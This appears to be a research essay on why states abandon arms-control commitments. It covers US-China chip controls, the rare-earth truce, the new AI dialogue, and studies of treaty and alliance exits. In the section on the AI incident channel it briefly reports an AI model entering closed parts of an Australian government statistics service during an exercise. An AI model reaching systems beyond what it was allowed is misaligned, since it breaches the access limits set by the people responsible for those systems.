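Washington's position on military AI changed after Trump took office. In 2024 the United States voted for a UN resolution on the subject sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. In November 2025 it voted against a similar one, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no. The resolution's main practical step was a three-day exchange of views, but the US delegation warned in its *Explanation of vote* of centralised control over "a critical technology" and American "warfighters". It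 said the United States would welcome discussion of the topic outside the UN.

The next REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, was outside the UN, and the United States did not endorse its document either, so dislike of the UN was only part of the reason. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that the document set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and sharing information about national oversight. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which each government wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself while its adversaries move fast.

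The American retreat on military AI was driven more by the weapons themselves than the refusal in Paris was. Klare connects the UN vote with Trump's aim of winning a "race" for dominance in AI, and a government that believes it is in such a race will see any restraint as a possible loss. The change of administration still decided the timing, because the rivalry with China was just as real in 2024, when Biden's officials voted yes.

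The nuclear powers showed the same reluctance more plainly in December 2025, when the General Assembly called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, the United Nations reported. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and RSIS notes that every other nuclear-armed state also voted against or abstained. They did so because they did not want other countries setting conditions on their arsenals, not in retaliation for anything.

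Some direct evidence of linkage comes from A Coruña, but it concerns smaller states. Several attendees told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies, and doubt about the future of their relationship, made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories, including Denmark. The later signatures might mean that the hesitation passed, or only that some governments needed more time for paperwork.

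RSIS found that fewer countries had endorsed the A Coruña document than either of its predecessors, and that no delegation had indicated whether a fourth summit would follow. It thought the Netherlands and South Korea could keep the process going without the great powers. It also urged any future summit to focus on putting the existing principles into practice, since governments had already produced three documents.

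## American chip controls, Chinese rare earths and the AI dialogue, 2022 to 2026

While other governments drafted declarations on AI, the United States and China were in a dispute over the chips that frontier AI runs on. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after ones, and since October 2022 Washington has restricted which of them Chinese buyers can have. In 2025 China, which refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, began requiring licences to export some of them. Manufacturers need these 17 metals for the magnets in car motors, missiles and other products. Both governments said they were protecting national security, then relaxed some of their rules in a trade truce. The talks that maintained the truce also produced a US-Chinese dialogue on the dangers of AI.

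### Why Washington restricted the chips

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began requiring a licence to sell China the fastest AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS said China was using such chips to build advanced weapons and speed up military decisions. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said the aim was to keep "sensitive technologies with military applications" away from China's armed forces and security services. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

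Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, distinguished security from trade most clearly in April 2023. She said the controls were "not designed for us to gain a competitive economic advantage", and that Washington would not compromise on its security concerns even when they hurt its economic interests. This declared position implied that Washington would not trade the controls for concessions. Beijing never accepted the distinction, and Sullivan's remark blurred it, since a lead in AI has commercial as well as military value.

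Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that fell just under the limits. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia then produced the H20, which was weak at training new models but good at running existing ones.

### The H20 and the magnets

In April 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in steps to 145 percent. On 4 April China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Five days later the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia set aside $5.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell and related costs.

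The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva in May, but it nearly collapsed within weeks. China was slow to approve magnet exports, some car makers had to halt production, and Washington restricted sales of chip-design software. In London in June, China agreed to approve the magnet export licences and the United States agreed to lift its newest restrictions. Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, told Congress that month that there had been no trade of chips for rare earths.

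On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences for the H20. The next day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the administration had made the chip part of the trade deal on magnets. Bessent himself called the ban a negotiating chip.

A second exchange began on 29 September, when BIS extended the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies, to any firm at least 50 percent owned by companies on the list. Beijing said this broke the truce. On 9 October it announced that it would also control goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and that it would review case by case any exports meant for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each side suspended its new rule for a year.

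| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Bars the H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| June and July 2025 | Lifts curbs on chip-design software, then promises H20 licences | Agrees to approve rare-earth exports |
| September and October 2025 | Extends the Entity List to subsidiaries | Extends its controls to goods made abroad |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year |
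| November 2026 | Extends the suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends its suspension by two months |

The latest American and Chinese extensions also came together. BIS moved its deadline from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, according to Digitimes' *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that Beijing announced its own two-month extension on 9 November.

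### Were the chips traded?

American officials have continued to deny bargaining over chip controls. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there had been no discussions of chip export controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. That may be true of the meeting, but it does not cover the earlier bargains.

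The H20 decision fits the pattern of a linkage reversal. Neither the chip nor its military uses had changed between April and July 2025, while China's restrictions on magnet exports were a new kind of pressure and were hurting American factories. Internal papers are closed, but Lutnick's public explanation is almost as good a source, because he was admitting to something his colleague had denied a month earlier. Officials also argued that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best product and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. They could have made that argument in April, when the same administration barred the sale.

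The subsidiary rule is an even clearer case. Washington issued it to stop blacklisted companies from buying through firms they owned. It then suspended the rule in a deal that also suspended China's October controls, although the companies could evade the list as easily as before the rule. The two suspensions were set to end at nearly the same time, which is hard to explain except as an exchange.

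Washington also held back measures to protect the truce. CSIS reports that in December 2025 the administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American telephone networks, because officials feared that sanctions would hurt the trade deal. According to Heritage Foundation (2026), both governments put preserving the truce first in Beijing in May 2026, and neither had announced new tariffs or export controls by early June. This suited China, which was trying to prevent such measures, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026).

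### The H200 and the money

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power by the export rules' measure. The government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. In August, Nvidia had agreed to a similar arrangement for the H20, giving the government 15 percent of its Chinese revenue. Trump said that Xi had responded positively to the news.

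Linkage explains the H200 decision less well than the H20 decision. The truce was already five weeks old, and China announced no concession in return. China did not seem eager for the chips either. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed some Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had reportedly shipped none because Beijing was restricting purchases. If Beijing had bargained hard for the H200, it would probably have let Chinese companies buy it.

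Commercial interest explains more. Nvidia had lobbied hard for access to the Chinese market. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips would keep it from developing its own. That security argument could be right. But a fee paid to the US Treasury does not make a chip less dangerous, so officials who regarded the H200 as a serious military risk would have had little reason to accept one. The H200 reversal seems to have come from a changed view of the chip's strategic value, which Nvidia encouraged and improved relations during the truce made easier.

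The United States had not entirely abandoned Yellen's position. Nvidia still could not sell China its newest chips. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that they were ordering few of them as China tried to build its own chips.

### A rule that waited six months

The truce also affected how firmly Washington enforced the remaining limits. Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres abroad, and American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says there is no evidence of such exports and that it takes its legal obligations seriously.

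Caputo and Curi's sources say that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, and that Lutnick stalled each time. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned that the controls "will start a trade war with China". His colleagues replied that China was already doing what he feared. A Commerce spokeswoman denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. Commerce and the Justice Department said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that the case had since become a criminal inquiry.

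On 13 November Bessent said on television that he was frustrated with the delay. Associated Press' *Bessent blames Lutnick's U.S. Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips* (2026) called this an unusually public rebuke. Lutnick also had a possible conflict of interest. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that connects his family's firm to a Malaysian data centre that may serve Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The connection doesn't show that business interests influenced him, and Trump gave a different explanation for the delay. He told reporters that acting could cause a "blow-up with China" at a time of very good relations, and that he understood both sides, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. On this account, Trump accepted that a security measure could wait to protect the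 wider relationship with China.

A scandal at Nvidia ended the wait. Huang resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Four days later, BIS issued a rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Suppliers now need a licence to equip any data centre in the world that serves companies based in China, above a threshold of 12 million units of processing power, roughly that of 760 H200 chips. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the company is American and files monthly reports.

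BIS issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion and a departure from what the two countries had agreed, and promised "necessary measures". The summit went ahead three days later. News came on 24 November that China had extended another suspension, covering restrictions on critical minerals, until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). Lutnick's prediction of a trade war had not come true by early December.

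### The first AI talks

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, chiefly the chip controls. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. Chips were therefore a grievance within the AI talks from the start, whereas China stopped its nuclear talks with the United States in July 2024 over Taiwan, a dispute outside the subject of those talks.

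In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They included no way to verify this, and one would be hard to devise because neither military would open its command systems to the other. The pledge did not require either government to change what it said it was already doing. Neither government withdrew it as their trade and technology disputes continued. On 2 December the United States tightened its chip controls again, and the next day China banned exports to American buyers of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons.

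### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's administration held no AI talks with China in its first year. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the Chinese government announced a future dialogue on AI but gave no date, and Washington at first made no similar announcement. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials planned to meet before Xi's state visit to the United States.

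The Treasury led the American preparations. Treasury Secretary Bessent worked on a channel for AI incidents at meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the visit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). He was also one of the main American negotiators with Beijing on trade, including tariffs.

The results came out together on 26 September. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) lists a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue due in November. It also lists a two-month extension of the truce, continued work on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, Chinese purchases of American coal, efforts to restore rare-earth shipments, and a promised memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. Neither government said that the AI items depended on the trade items, but they came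 from one negotiation, and each side could count all of them in judging whether the visit was worthwhile.

Trump accepted the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. That reluctance restricts what the dialogue can achieve, since limits on training or release would slow the leading country, while an alert system would barely affect it.

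### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent outlined his hopes for the next summit. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also discussed tariff cuts and farm purchases.

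Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In public remarks that day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An arrangement between the two governments could fit both positions, because it would not be a global rule.

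Bessent announced the most substantial result the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He spoke first of "any military decisions" and later of "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version of the pledge but might comply with the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

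Even the narrow version goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also a partial return for both countries, since neither had endorsed the A Coruña principles on military AI nine months earlier. Bessent's account suggests that both governments objected partly to the forum, and are willing to say things to each other that they won't say at a meeting of 85 countries.

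Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement. He also said the proper chip restrictions were now in place, which China could take to mean either that no more are coming or that those just imposed will stay.

### What remains undecided

The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, while China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent included pre-release testing and human authority in the expected agenda, but the Chinese summary mentioned neither. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a date for the November session.

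Neither government has said who will staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident, or what a government should do after it receives an alert. Earlier in 2026, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered parts of an Australian government statistics service that were closed to the public. It is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing if something similar happened to a Chinese system, or how Beijing would know that it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

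The Cold War hotlines that commentators often mention were simpler than an AI hotline would be, because both sides knew what a missile launch was. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, and expects distrust to slow even those.

### Does the tie to trade help the dialogue?

The case that it helps begins with how the dialogue came about. In its first year the Trump administration showed little interest in AI safety talks with anyone, and China had let its own nuclear consultations with Washington lapse. Both governments wanted the trade truce, and adding AI to a summit they already needed was an easy way to make the visit look productive. This resembles the prediction of Musgrave's model that a package can pass when its parts would stall separately. Breaking off the dialogue would then have put at risk tariff cuts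 that China wanted and rare earths that American factories needed. Beijing's restraint in November fits this account. It had a new grievance over chips, a subject it had raised in Geneva in 2024, but went ahead with the summit anyway. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, saw the new working groups as an effort to make stability more durable than the two leaders' personal relationship.

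The case against the AI dialogue surviving a trade fight begins with the record of trade truces. The Geneva truce of May 2025 was in trouble within weeks, and the American rule on subsidiaries that September drew a Chinese response in ten days. The present arrangement has deadlines on 10 January and 27 January 2027. China also suspended climate talks over Taiwan in 2022, which showed that it will cancel useful talks to make a point. The AI dialogue has no treaty or notice period, and at least on the American side, the minister responsible for it would be busy with the trade fight. The channel would matter most if a serious AI incident happened during a tariff war, when officials would be least inclined to use it.

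The second danger seems larger over any period longer than a few months. All the evidence that the dialogue is resilient comes from a time when both governments wanted the truce, and the November rule was a modest test, since Washington had delayed it for half a year and left the H200 on sale. Nobody yet knows whether the dialogue could survive a collapse of the truce. Tying the two together has a drawback even while the truce holds, because Washington postponed a measure it considered necessary for security to avoid a quarrel. An American official who wants both tight chip controls and an AI dialogue may have to give up one to get the other.

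Trade talks and AI talks would be difficult to separate completely. Chip controls are both a trade grievance for China and Washington's main tool for slowing Chinese AI, so any serious discussion of the pace of AI development would eventually have to cover them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they would have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce.

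## What the cases share, and what larger samples of treaties show

The reversals below run from 1978 to 2026. In the third column, "none" means the main cause was not an outside quarrel or bargain, and the actual cause follows. The table includes one national rule, the American ban on selling H20 chips to China, because Washington had implied that it would not trade such controls away.

| State and commitment | Stage reached | Outside cause | Direction | Did conduct change? | Did the position return? |
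|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Indian Ocean talks, 1978 | Talks | War in the Horn of Africa | Away | No limit existed to break | No |
| United States, arms transfer talks, 1978–79 | Talks | Opening to China, crisis in Iran, Soviet brigade in Cuba | Away | Yes, Carter dropped his own sales ceiling in 1980 | No |
| United States, SALT II, 1980 | Signed | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Away | Little, most limits held until 1986 | No |
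| Soviet Union, INF talks, 1983 | Talks | None: arrival of American missiles | Away | Yes, more SS-20 bases | Yes, in 1985 |
| Soviet Union, INF package, 1987 | Talks | Reform at home, European opinion, American politics | Towards | Yes, 1,846 missiles destroyed | Does not apply |
| India, nuclear test ban, 1996 | Final text | None: wish to keep the option to test | Away | Yes, tests in 1998 | Partly, after the tests |
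| Russia, START II, 1998–99 | Signed | Air strikes on Iraq and Yugoslavia | Away | Only the vote slipped | Yes, in 2000 |
| United States, INF Treaty, 2019 | In force | None: Russian and Chinese missiles | Away | Yes, a launcher in the Philippines in 2024 | No |
| Russia, New START, 2022–23 | In force | War in Ukraine (probable) | Away | Inspections and data stopped, limits roughly held | No, the treaty expired |
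| China, climate and military talks, 2022 | Talks | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Away | Contacts stopped | Yes, in 2023 |
| China, nuclear consultations, 2024 | Talks | Arms sales to Taiwan (unresolved) | Away | Build-up continued | Not in the same form |
| United States, AI declarations, 2025 | Non-binding text | None: change of government | Away | Yes, Trump revoked Biden's testing order | Partly, in New Delhi |
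| Britain, Paris AI statement, 2025 | Non-binding text | Trade with Washington (unresolved) | Away | No sign of it | Yes, in New Delhi |
| United States, H20 chip ban, 2025 | National rule | Chinese limits on magnets | Away | Yes, Washington promised licences | No |
| Five European states, landmine ban, 2025–26 | In force | None: fear of a Russian invasion | Away | Yes, two planned to make mines | Too early to say |

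Eight of the fifteen had a main cause outside the weapon, if New START counts among them, and two are unresolved.

### Where outside quarrels do their damage

Disputes over other issues mostly disrupted commitments that no treaty had yet made binding. Of the eight linkage reversals, only New START involved a treaty in force, and Russia suspended its participation without withdrawing. The governments that withdrew from treaties in force, the United States in 2019 and the five European states, acted for reasons to do with the weapons themselves. The INF Treaty stayed in force for five years after Russia seized Crimea.

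This is partly because an angry government can stop talks or a ratification vote by doing nothing, whereas a treaty in force continues unless somebody acts. Disputes about weapons also stopped talks in 1983 and kept India from signing a treaty in 1996, so an unfinished agreement is fragile whatever the dispute is about.

Only in SALT II and New START did the numerical limits last longer than the meetings and inspections around them. Breaking a limit, unlike cancelling a meeting, invites the rival to build more weapons too, as Russia had reason to fear in 2023. When the dispute is about the weapon itself, states may break the limit first. According to the United States, Russia tested a missile banned by the INF Treaty for years while still a party to it.

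The cases give little support to the idea that states often return to their earlier positions once a quarrel eases. Apart from Gorbachev's move towards agreement in 1987, there were seven linkage reversals, and only two ended in a return. The Duma approved START II 16 months after its first postponement, and China reopened its climate and military channels within about the same time. In the other five, something else changed in the meantime. For example, the United States came to want a larger fleet near the Gulf, and voters replaced Carter with Reagan. The military case can change during a long quarrel, and then settling the quarrel no longer brings the state back.

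A state's return to talks is also weaker evidence of linkage than it appears. The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks over the arrival of American missiles and came back 16 months later, while those missiles were still in place.

The cases differ more clearly in what governments did with their weapons afterward. In all four reversals where a weapon was the deciding issue, the government went on to test, deploy, expand or plan to produce it. But after most of the linkage reversals over arms, the government did nothing that the abandoned agreement would have forbidden.

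The sample is small and includes only cases in which a government changed its position. It leaves out disputes that did not harm arms talks, such as those over the bombing of North Vietnam before the 1972 Moscow summit and embassy spying in 1987. Estimating how often commitments fail, and whether linking issues makes failure more likely, requires counting the agreements that survived as well.

### How often states leave

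States seldom leave treaties. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) found 1,547 withdrawals, against 32,021 ratifications, for multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. Of the 5,416 such treaties concluded since 1945, only 191, or 3.5 percent, had any withdrawals. Among those concluded in the first five years after the Second World War, the figure was 14 percent, possibly because many had gone out of date.

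Helfer simply counts withdrawals, and the count leaves out bilateral treaties such as SALT, INF and New START, partly because the records are less reliable. That is a large gap for arms control, and Helfer notes that withdrawals from bilateral treaties are much more numerous. The count also omits threats to leave, and it treats all withdrawals alike, so a state that drops an obsolete convention after joining its replacement counts the same as one that leaves in protest.

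Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, used a narrower definition and counted 572 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state left a multilateral treaty while others stayed bound, against 74,255 ratifications. That is under 1 percent, compared with almost 5 percent in Helfer's data. Neither figure is a yearly risk, because neither accounts for how long each state had been a member.

Schmidt mainly studied what happens to the state that leaves. He compared how often the treaty's other members ratified new agreements with that state before and after its exit, and did the same for countries outside the treaty. In the seven years after an exit, the members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the state that had left. Outsiders showed no similar change. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, while exits from human rights and environmental treaties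 did not. Linkage therefore also means that a state leaving an arms treaty can expect less cooperation on other subjects. Relations that were already worsening could explain both the exit and the drop in new agreements, but Schmidt argues that cooperation should then have begun to fall before the state left. Counting ratifications also gives a minor customs accord the same weight as a major treaty.

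International organisations lose members at a similarly slow pace. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 488 exits since 1914. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, the two scholars say the data cover 534 organisations and 198 countries, and that exits have not become more common over the past 10 to 15 years. They found that states often leave after trying and failing to reform the organisation from inside. Many countries eventually rejoin.

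The history of the UN agencies fits this. According to Helfer, the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization and two other agencies in the 1950s and later rejoined. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s, and rejoined both after they had changed.

A state can apply to rejoin an organisation it has left, because the organisation continues without it. A two-party arms treaty ends when either state leaves, so a later government that wants to return has to negotiate from the start. This probably explains why returns are common among the organisations and rare among the arms agreements. The 488 exits are also limited evidence about arms agreements, because most organisations exist to provide services and a say in decisions, and few restrict what weapons a member's army may own.

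### Why states break alliances

Military alliances are closer to arms treaties, because both are promises about the use of force that no court can enforce. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) records how 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989, ended. Members broke 105 and renegotiated 75, and only 47 ended on schedule.

Leeds and Savun then estimated how different conditions affected an alliance's risk of ending in a particular way at any given time. When they studied broken alliances, for instance, they removed each renegotiated alliance from the sample as of the date it was renegotiated, so that not every ending counted as a betrayal.

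Their most relevant result is that, with other conditions held equal, members were 62 percent less likely to break an alliance if its text also promised cooperation on something else, such as trade, territory or minority rights. This suggests that tying issues together makes a commitment last longer.

They also found that when a member formed an alliance with an outside state, the risk that the old alliance would end early rose by 226 percent. They warn that this figure is probably too high, because a state that already wants to leave will look for a new ally. Still, the pattern resembles December 1978, when the approaching agreement with China made Washington unwilling even to hear Soviet proposals about East Asia. A shift of more than 10 percent in either member's share of world power raised the risk by 88 percent, and a change in either member's political institutions raised it by 53 percent.

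Leeds and Savun found that formal ratification made no clear difference to whether members broke an alliance, but they compared ratified treaties with executive agreements and exchanges of notes, which also took effect. In the fifteen reversals, treaties in force did better than unratified ones. Together, these results suggest that being in force may protect a commitment more than a formal procedure does.

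The main weakness of this evidence is that governments choose what to put in an alliance. Friendly states may be more likely to add a trade clause and also less likely to betray each other, so an effect of friendship could look like an effect of the clause. Leeds and Savun say their design cannot separate the two. Allies also usually share an enemy, whereas the parties to an arms treaty are often enemies. The figures come from a draft, but *Terminating Alliances*, the version published in 2007, reports the same effect of linkage in general terms.

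### Linkage that brings agreement

Poast has produced the most direct evidence that linkage helps negotiators reach a deal. Most datasets contain only signed treaties, so they can't show whether an offer made signature more likely. Poast searched diplomatic histories for failed negotiations too, and assembled 308 alliance negotiations from 1815 to 1945 that involved at least one European power, of which 127 ended without agreement.

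Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, matched negotiations from 1860 to 1945 that included an offer of trade cooperation to similar ones that did not. An offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have left out some offers made in talks that failed, which would make this estimate too high. After allowing for that, Poast put the effect at 23 points at most.

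For 1815 to 1859, Poast found the reverse: trade offers lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. The proposed explanation is that European governments did not yet value free trade, which became an accepted tool of diplomacy only after Britain and France signed a trade treaty in 1860. A sweetener works only if the other side wants it, and an unwanted one may look like weakness or a trap.

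Only 12 of the 308 negotiations involved a trade offer, so both estimates are based on very few cases. The direction of the later result is believable, but its size could easily be wrong.

Trade clauses also seem to have made alliances more reliable. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals and are therefore risky to defend. Those with trade provisions in their alliances were invaded and occupied less often than the others, and their allies broke the alliance terms less often.

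These findings differ from the fifteen reversals, in which outside issues mostly did damage, because the issues were connected differently. Poast, like Leeds and Savun, studied benefits that the parties had built into the same bargain, so a state that broke its military promise could lose the trade as well. The Indian Ocean talks offered the Soviet Union no such benefit for restraint in Africa, and the climate talks offered the United States none for restraint over Taiwan. In those cases, a government held up an agreement over an issue that the agreement did not cover. The package that brought Ukraine into the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994 belongs with Poast's cases. The trade truce that produced the American and Chinese dialogue on AI may belong there too, although no text makes either depend on the other.

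### Which presidents can get a treaty approved

In the United States, a president must also bargain at home to get a treaty ratified, and some presidents must concede more than others. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz explain this in *The Ratification Premium* as a problem of trust. The president and a few specialist senators know whether it is safe to cut weapons, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. That senator finds a hawk's signature more reassuring than a dove's, because a dove would like to cut anyway and might sign even if the other side were likely to cheat.

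A dovish president can solve this by getting a hawkish specialist to vouch for the treaty. In return, the specialist can demand concessions, usually extra spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium. They argue that concessions on unrelated subjects would work poorly, because a senator who traded an endorsement for something like a new motorway would no longer be a believable witness on national security.

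Their evidence is a formal model and two pairs of treaties, with no statistical estimate. The Senate approved SALT I's treaty on missile defences by 88 votes to 2 under Nixon, whose concessions to win support were mostly weapons programmes he wanted anyway. Barack Obama won approval for New START by 71 to 26 after agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Of the fifteen major arms control agreements since 1945 that they list, Republican presidents signed nine, and Congress approved all nine, though two waited until 1990. Democrats signed six and won approval for four. That difference is too small to be statistically significant. The model assumes that the foreign government can only accept or refuse a deal, and leaves out how it might react to the extra weapons.

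Kreps and colleagues think that Carter came close to winning Senate approval for SALT II by bargaining over defence spending with Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democratic senator. They blame the failure on the Soviet brigade in Cuba, the hostage crisis in Iran and the invasion of Afghanistan, which convinced senators that Moscow could not be trusted. The hostile report that the Armed Services Committee adopted a week before the invasion suggests that the treaty's chances were worse than they think. But their account explains how a distant war can stop an arms treaty even if nobody wants to punish the other side.

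### Treaties that served other purposes

Some arms agreements exist because of issues beyond the weapon itself. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the Cold War treaties of the 1960s and early 1970s were one tool in a wider effort to prevent war and protect the superpowers' position in the world, and that keeping the nuclear balance stable was only part of that effort.

Cameron's best example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Between 1958 and 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev twice demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin. Drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, Cameron reads these demands as a sign that the Soviets feared West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons. The test ban made that harder, because a country without the bomb would struggle to develop one without testing in the atmosphere. American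 and Soviet officials also reached an unwritten understanding that West Germany would have less reason to build a bomb if Moscow left Berlin alone, and that building one would put Berlin at risk.

Washington also had outside motives for SALT I. By late 1970 Nixon had made little progress on Vietnam or relations with China, and Cameron writes that the White House sped up the arms talks because it needed a success somewhere. The framework for the 1972 agreements followed in May 1971. On this reading, the unpopular war in Vietnam pushed Washington towards an arms agreement, the opposite of the effect another war had nine years later.

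Cameron's essay mostly synthesises other historians' work on American policy, so it covers Soviet leaders' aims in less depth. Its argument also doesn't imply that the military terms were unimportant. Nixon's negotiators fought hard over the number of missiles, and preventing nuclear war was the main aim of the wider strategy.

A state can also use arms control to divide its adversaries. In *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy*, Crawford and Vu (2021) argue that offering a limit to one member of a hostile alliance can change how threatened that member feels, how far its allies trust it, and what it thinks it gives up by making a commitment. They find this motive in three major negotiations on strategic weapons.

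Suppose Arden faces Belmar and Belmar's ally, Corland, and offers missile cuts to Belmar alone. If Belmar accepts, it has less to fear from Arden and needs Corland less. Corland sees its ally making a private bargain with the enemy and begins to wonder whether Belmar would still fight for it. Even militarily trivial cuts may therefore be very valuable to Arden, because they can divide the allies. But if Belmar and Corland fall out for some other reason, Arden already has what it wanted and may lose interest in the treaty, even though the missiles are unchanged.

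Fear of offending a partner can also keep a state out of a negotiation, as fear of upsetting China did in the 1978 arms transfer talks. Cameron describes similar strains after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when governments in both Eastern and Western Europe suspected the superpowers of making deals at their expense. A state loses from such suspicion among its own partners but gains from it among its adversary's.

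### Is "unrelated to the weapon" a clean category?

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed a party to leave if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had put its supreme interests in danger. A quarrel over Vietnam or Berlin was not supposed to be enough. But as Helfer notes, citing the lawyer Abram Chayes, the departing state alone decides whether the events are extraordinary and whether they relate to the treaty. The clause therefore constrains how a government describes its reason for leaving much more than it constrains the reason itself.

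Some outside events are clearly unrelated to the subject of a negotiation and others clearly bear on it, but some are harder to classify. Nancy Pelosi's trip to Taiwan had nothing to do with the climate talks it stopped. The invasion of Ukraine made landmines more useful to Finland, so a war Finland was not fighting gave it a reason to want the weapon. The invasion of Afghanistan falls between these cases because senators used it as evidence in judging whether Moscow would keep its word.

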